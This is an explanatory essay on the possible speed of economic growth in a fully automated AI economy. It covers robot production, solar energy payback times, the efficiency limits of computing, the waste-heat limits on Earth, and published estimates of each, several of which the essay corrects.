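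The acceleration comes from costs falling as an industry's total production grows, a pattern called an experience curve. In the economy as a whole, total production has to double about three times before costs halve. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots cost half as much, they multiply twice as fast. They think the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their cost halves. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and ends when the doubling time has fallen to an eighth of a year, or about six weeks.

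| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until robots double every six weeks | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.25 | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 | 33,000-fold |

This leaves out construction time. If each new factory still took three months to start producing, an eightfold fall in cost would bring the doubling time down only to three months. For it to fall further, experience would also have to make factories quicker to build.

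### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect far less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise world output by no more than 1 to 2 percent in total over a decade. The magazine article *Eureka all day long* traces this to an assumption that AI can do only about 5 percent of tasks more cheaply than people can. If AI made those tasks a quarter cheaper, for example, costs across the economy would fall by little more than 1 percent. An estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, falls in between. In its simulations to 2045, an economy that uses autonomous AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year than one that limits AI to tools.

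Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics". This is a fair reading of Acemoglu. The 5 percent figure relies partly on research from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Such slow growth is also hard to produce in an economy that machines run entirely. In Part 2, even when people consume 80 percent of output, as Americans do now, energy production doubles in under six years if there are no construction delays.

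Automation could remain incomplete for a long time, however, and the few tasks that still needed people would eventually limit growth, as vitamin parts would in a lunar factory. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold once everyone switched to those tasks. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at Binder's pace. If they had to do one task in four, production could double only twice. Binder expects AI to master the last tasks before all the workers have switched to them. But switching may be harder than this calculation implies, because the jobs could be in remote places or need years of training.

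Permits and politics may be a greater obstacle. Governments could restrict automated factories, as several places have already done with new data centres. Binder argues that a ban would have to hold everywhere, because any country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weaker one against a delay of ten or twenty years, especially if the leading powers agreed on the delay and controlled the supply of advanced chips.

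Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or a little over three doublings. Growth far beyond that would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted, such as more computing, weapons or projects in space. An arms race could use up almost any amount of production, though ordinary consumers probably could not.

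Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed many of these objections. They judged explosive growth, defined as growth about ten times faster than today's, plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought confidence in it was unwarranted. The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, since the calculation rules out the idea that steel, copper or construction time would hold a fully automated economy to today's growth rate, but does not show whether anyone will build one.

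### Could the machines manage without people?

Full automation would require the same closure that NASA's lunar designers wanted from their 100-ton seed, but across a whole economy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency, which an AI population passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

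Current AI is far from this point. It runs on electricity from a grid whose power stations need human staff, as the research group AI Impacts points out. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how quickly that number could fall in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

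Cotra and Binder disagree with Lee partly about robot bodies. Cotra believes that poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware does, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Binder agrees, pointing out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Lee thinks that robot hands are still far cruder than human ones, and that reliability is an even bigger problem. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, but he worries that robots would have to go back to the factory every week for repairs such as replacing a worn-out elbow motor.

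At Binder's prices, a robot that works nonstop for a week replaces about $5,000 of labour, so its owner gains nothing if it then needs a $5,000 repair. A $30,000 robot that is beyond repair after six weeks only breaks even. Frequent breakdowns wouldn't matter much if repairs were cheap and other robots could do them, but they would make robots unprofitable if each repair needed a skilled technician.

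Lee also doubts that AI would have all the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what technicians know about particular machines is not written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because more chips would be very profitable, and she expects future AI to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for chip factories but less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream, where automation would earn much less.

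The last few percent of physical work may also need a disproportionate number of people. Lee imagines robots doing 99 percent of a job in a Chilean mine, with someone on site for the rest. Every mine, forest and telephone line would need someone too, so he thinks a mostly automated civilisation would still need far more than a few thousand people, though he does not know whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

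An economy could grow very fast well before it passed Cotra's test, because people would still be there to help. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she separates three stages for any industry. At "adequacy", machines could just about keep the industry going if all the people left. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. She writes that no major industry has reached even adequacy, since farm machinery, for example, would stand idle without farmers. An industrial explosion could probably begin somewhere between adequacy and parity.

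### Robots in 2026

Companies are shipping many more humanoid robots than a year ago, but estimates of the number differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three figures for the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry group claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Chinese makers supplied more than 97 percent of global shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

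The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. A fourth count, of 36,000, includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that only 6,000 of the 36,000 were full-size humanoids with AI control. Prices also vary widely. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, while Binder puts the price of full-size robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

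Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. Such sales help manufacturers gain experience and cut costs, but few of these robots are used to make anything, including other robots.

Elon Musk has predicted at least 100 million humanoids by 2031. If shipments reach about 55,000 in 2026 and continue at their current, exceptional pace of quadrupling every year, the total will be only about 75 million by the end of 2031. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 if robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges. To reach that output, production would have to double every six or seven months, compared with 10 to 16 months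 for more established kinds of robot.

Tesla's plans are slower than its chief executive's forecast. Its production line in Fremont, California, has started up, but the company is aiming for volume production only in the last quarter of 2027 and eventually a million robots a year, according to CFi.CN's *特斯拉Optimus量产提速 人形机器人进入0-1兑现期* (2026). At a million a year, the factory would need 20 years to build the 20 million robots that are working in Binder's model within about four years of full automation.

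## How much faster could growth go before physics stops it?

Binder's doubling times come from current and past production methods. He next asked how fast a more advanced economy could grow, starting with energy because every industry needs it. According to his tables, an automated economy that used mostly fossil fuels and ran its plants nonstop could grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If it ran on electricity from today's solar farms instead, each farm would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as its whole supply chain used. The power supply would then limit growth, and the maximum rate would fall to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months.

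### A solar farm that lasts one year

Better chemistry could not shorten the payback time much. The best steel and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy per kilogram, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Binder's design therefore saves energy mainly by using less material.

His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Inside the film, two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, generate the electricity. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, while an ordinary glass-covered panel weighs around 11 kilograms. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 40 watts, averaged over day and night in a sunny place, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

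Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into making power available at night and far from the desert, where it is more useful. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build for each watt it delivers, which gives a payback time of 10.4 days. The panels account for 17 percent of that energy, batteries for 19 percent, and electrical equipment for 64 percent, mostly for the transmission line's aluminium cable and steel towers.

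The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but the ore costs almost nothing. Without the batteries, the line would have to carry the whole day's energy in the hours around noon and would need about 2.5 times as much conductor. On a 1,000 km line, the batteries save more energy than they use.

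Designing the system to last one year instead of 25 removes most of the protective material. As with the less durable machines Binder considered earlier, replacing worn-out panels would take a negligible share of a fast-growing fleet's output. Even if growth stopped, replacing everything once a year would use only about 3 percent of the energy produced. (It would also mean throwing away more than 50 million tonnes of film a year at today's level of world energy use.)

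### Adding the factories

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, chemical plants and vehicles that make the system. In a slow-growing industry, a factory spreads that energy over many years of output. In an industry growing at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so most factories have had little time to repay theirs. Binder's limit on the growth rate becomes

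g × P + g² × K = 1,

where P is the payback time without factories. To find K, he multiplies each process's share of P by the time its factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it, then adds up the results. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for 3.0 of the 10.4 days. A smelting cell embodies 2.6 terajoules and each year produces metal that embodies 62, so it breaks even after about 16 days. Smelting therefore contributes about 46 to K, which totals 154 when time is in days.

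The equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Processing materials and building the factories also take time, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

| Design | Energy payback today (days) | Energy payback at the thermodynamic floor (days) | Fastest doubling with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 10 |
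| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 | 3.4 | 16 |

Binder finds that the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if materials wait 12 days at every link in the supply chain. That is still far quicker than most industries manage now. He assumed earlier that the energy for buildings is used an average of six months before start-up. If the energy here had to be used that far ahead, an energy payback time of ten days would allow doubling only about every two months, before counting the factories.

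### What the ten days leave out

Making energy completely free in Binder's tables raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth, so cheap energy would not make the rest of the economy double in weeks.

The tables also show that a limit based on one industry can be loose. In the fossil-fuelled economy, every industry Binder lists could double within about four weeks if it had to supply only its own product, but the whole economy takes seven months because each industry also needs what the others make. The doubling time of ten days to a month for solar power could be too short by a similar factor. Binder does not expect mining and smelting to slow growth much, but he leaves out robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains he thinks could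 be more of a constraint.

The design is also uncertain. Nobody makes these perovskite films on a large scale. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Claude helped design this system too, and estimated the weight and construction time of the factories. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time before delays would be 32 days instead of 13, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on those estimates.

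Some materials would run short quickly. Binder says that demand for caesium and iodine would exceed known reserves at around 100 terawatts (TW) of power, about five times what the world uses now, and demand for tin would do so at around 1,000 TW. His figures imply lower limits of 60 to 70 TW for caesium and iodine and about 480 TW for tin. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Copper is a more serious problem than he suggests. He says it would run short only after panels covered most of the world's land, but his own table shows that the system would need all known copper resources at 1,700 TW, when panels would cover less than a third of the land.

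Growth this fast could not last long. Solar panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, which is eight doublings from today's energy use. At 16 days per doubling, energy use would reach that level in a little over four months.

### Why algae grow faster

The fastest algae double every couple of hours, using sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, so physics allows solar-powered things to reproduce much faster than Binder's system. An economy might not be able to grow that fast, because it needs to do things algae cannot, such as generate electricity, send energy over long distances and form strong, lasting structures.

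Algae also grow fast partly because they grow in a thin layer. Suppose they turn 5 percent of strong midday sunlight into living matter that contains 20 MJ per dry kilogram. In two hours, the sunlight on a square metre supports about 18 grams of growth. If a pond held 18 grams of algae per square metre, the algae could double in that time, but 180 grams would need 20 hours of midday sun. Binder concludes that nanotechnology that used all its energy where it collected it might double its energy supply in several days, with the thickness of the panels setting the limit. If it had to store power overnight and send it across a continent, doubling would still take weeks.

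Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies to suggest that computing power might double just as quickly. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies can become about 200 in eight days, and the number of fly brains doubles roughly every day. They acknowledge that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can, and that flexible computing hardware might take longer to make. They also argue that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest way of copying computing power. That is reasonable, but fly larvae eat fruit that a tree took months to make, much as a lunar factory might import its electronics. A chip industry would have to produce such inputs itself.

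### How efficient can computing become?

Thermodynamics also limits the energy efficiency of computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. Nvidia lists a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips as performing 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, which works out to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that each operation has to erase about ten bits (*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, 2025). The minimum is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and Rubin uses about five million times as much. The paper's own estimate, based on slightly different figures, is about three million.

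Ordinary chips will probably never get close to that limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the silicon transistors in nearly all of today's chips could become. Heat would keep randomly flipping a bit stored with the minimum energy, so reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. A simple 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors and perhaps 3,000, and each switch also takes energy to charge the wires between them. Lowering the voltage reduces the energy needed, but below about a tenth of a volt transistors no longer switch reliably.

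Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as an H100 after adjusting for precision. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. (They give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, apparently leaving out the factor of ln 2, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.) According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), efficiency has been doubling about every two years. At that rate, chips would reach 200 times the H100's efficiency in the late 2030s.

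Reversible computing could go further, and in principle beat the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy used in each step. Ho and colleagues excluded it because it would require a very different kind of chip.

Davidson and colleagues also estimated the limits of the other sources of AI progress. They estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), better chips by 6, and more chips by 5 if all the energy came from Earth. The total is 24, or 33 if the chips could use all the Sun's output.

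More than half of the 24 orders of magnitude come from software, which physics constrains least. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that an AI might need 10²⁹ to reach a similar level. This gives the first five orders of magnitude. They add between 4 and 12 more because people learn from poor data and brains are biologically constrained. The software estimate could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and a month later they reduced it from 13 to 12.

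The estimate for more chips is also high. It assumes that solar power on Earth could increase energy supply about 3,000-fold. If that means all energy use, the total would be 60,000 TW, ten times what Binder's panels would produce if they covered all land. If it means only electricity, the total would be about 10,000 TW, still more than the land could supply.

### Six doublings from today's energy use

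Waste heat also limits how large an economy on Earth can become. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple formula for the resulting warming:

ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1),

where T₀ is the original temperature (288 K for Earth), Q is the added heat and F is the sunlight the planet absorbs. For Earth, F is about 122,000 TW, while people use about 20 TW. One percent of absorbed sunlight is therefore about 1,200 TW, 60 times present energy use and only six doublings away.

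Balbi and Lingam identify two more dangerous levels of warming. A rapid warming of 6 K might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and with 42 K of warming the planet could start to lose its water to space. The table shows how soon energy use would cause each level of warming if all the energy came from sources like fusion or fossil fuels, counting only their direct heat.

| Warming | Added heat (TW) | Doublings from today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
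|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K (1% of absorbed sunlight) | 1,200 | 6 | 210 years | 6 years |
| 6 K | 10,000 | 9 | 320 years | 9 years |
| 42 K | 88,000 | 12 | 420 years | 12 years |
| 85 K (water boils) | 220,000 | 13 | 470 years | 13 years |

The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps heat. Spread over the planet, 1,200 TW is 2.4 watts per square metre. That is close to the 2.7 watts per square metre that Balbi and Lingam cite for the greenhouse gases people have added so far, which have already warmed Earth by more than 1 K.

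Solar power adds less heat than fusion because it warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly efficient black panel would add 30 percent as much heat as a fusion plant producing the same power. Real panels are less efficient. Suppose Binder's film reflects 10 percent of sunlight and covers desert that reflects 30 percent. It absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre to produce 40 watts of electricity, so each unit of electricity adds one unit of heat. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 units. The film would add no heat on ground that also reflects 10 percent.

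Fusion plants generating 6,000 TW of electricity would release 15,000 TW of heat, which would warm Earth by more than 8 K according to the simple formula. Solar panels generating the same amount would warm it much less, but covering all the land with them would destroy most life there.

### Estimates of the planetary limit

In 1999, Freitas used waste heat to estimate a limit on the total mass of working nanorobots. He took 1,000 TW as a fairly generous ceiling on their heat output, since climatologists had speculated that about 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice. If working nanorobots give off 10 megawatts per cubic metre, this ceiling allows about 10¹¹ kilograms of them worldwide. In a population of 10 billion, each person could have 10 kilograms of nanorobots using 100 kilowatts, about 40 times the average person's energy use today. The limit applies only to running robots, and it would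 be 100 times lower if they used 100 times as much power per cubic metre.

He rejected giant sunshades as a way around the limit because they would devastate photosynthesis. This seems too pessimistic for 1,000 TW, since a shade could offset that heat by blocking less than 1 percent of sunlight, and plants would lose about the same share of their light. His objection is much stronger against a shade that offset ten or twenty times as much heat.

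Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, an Earth-like planet will become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of starting to industrialise. By their formula, Earth would warm by 6 K about 960 years after 1800. They also calculate that no civilisation confined to such a planet could get beyond about 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use, with level 1 at 10,000 TW.

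That ceiling can't be right, because level 0.9 is 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm Earth by only 0.6 K. They seem to have entered the planet's tolerance for extra heat as a multiple of the sunlight Earth receives, instead of in watts per square metre. Correcting this raises the ceiling to about 1.2. Because growth is exponential, correcting this thousandfold error in the heat limit only roughly doubles their longest possible lifetime for a civilisation growing at 1 percent a year, to about 1,400 years.

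Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the most alarming estimate. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and calculate that energy use growing 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years. Their formula is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k, about 10, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use could grow before reaching the limit. That value assumes Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at 255 K. Starting from the actual 288 K shortens the time to 62 years.

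A much bigger problem is that they apply their 15 percent growth rate for data centres to all human energy use. They also say that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, but that is roughly the share of all data centres. If only data centres grew at 15 percent, from the 55 gigawatts they used in 2025, data centres would take about a century to boil the oceans. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100°C. If all energy use grew at 15 percent, Earth would warm by 6 K in about 42 years.

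These dates are not forecasts, because nobody has given a reason why 15 percent growth would continue for so long. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including higher energy prices and more efficient chips. Their calculation is more useful for comparing limits. They estimate that the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion, would last about 147 years at 15 percent growth, more than twice the time needed to reach the Kelvin Limit. Heat would therefore stop growth on Earth long before the fuel ran out. Their simulation leaves out this heat limit, so fusion keeps growing in it until the deuterium is gone in 2200.

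Moving industry into space would avoid the planetary limit, as Freitas, Balbi and Lingam, and Nachtrieb and Smith all point out. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.) This helps only if people also use the energy in space, because beaming it down to Earth would add heat much as a fusion plant does.

### Does thermodynamics rule out explosive growth?

The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath thinks physics will stop AI-driven growth much sooner. In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), he argues that real computers cannot reach the Landauer limit even in theory, and that large language models are especially wasteful. He adds that more efficient computing leads people to use more of it, so total energy use rises anyway, and that a faster-growing economy would also use more materials. He concludes that "rapidly tightening thermodynamic constraints" rule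 out explosive economic growth.

He is right about the Landauer limit, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* confirms that demand for computing is outpacing gains in efficiency. But growth only requires better chips or more of them, not chips that reach the Landauer limit. He also suggests that finding the most efficient possible AI may be a problem no computer can solve. Even if that is true, engineers could keep improving AI without finding the best design.

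His essay gives no numbers, but the estimates here leave a great deal of room for growth. If people kept all their waste heat below 1 percent of absorbed sunlight and used a tenth of that allowance for AI, AI could use about 120 terawatts. That is almost 7,000 times the average of about 18 gigawatts that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If chips also became 200 times as efficient, AI computing could grow more than a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, that would take 17 years.
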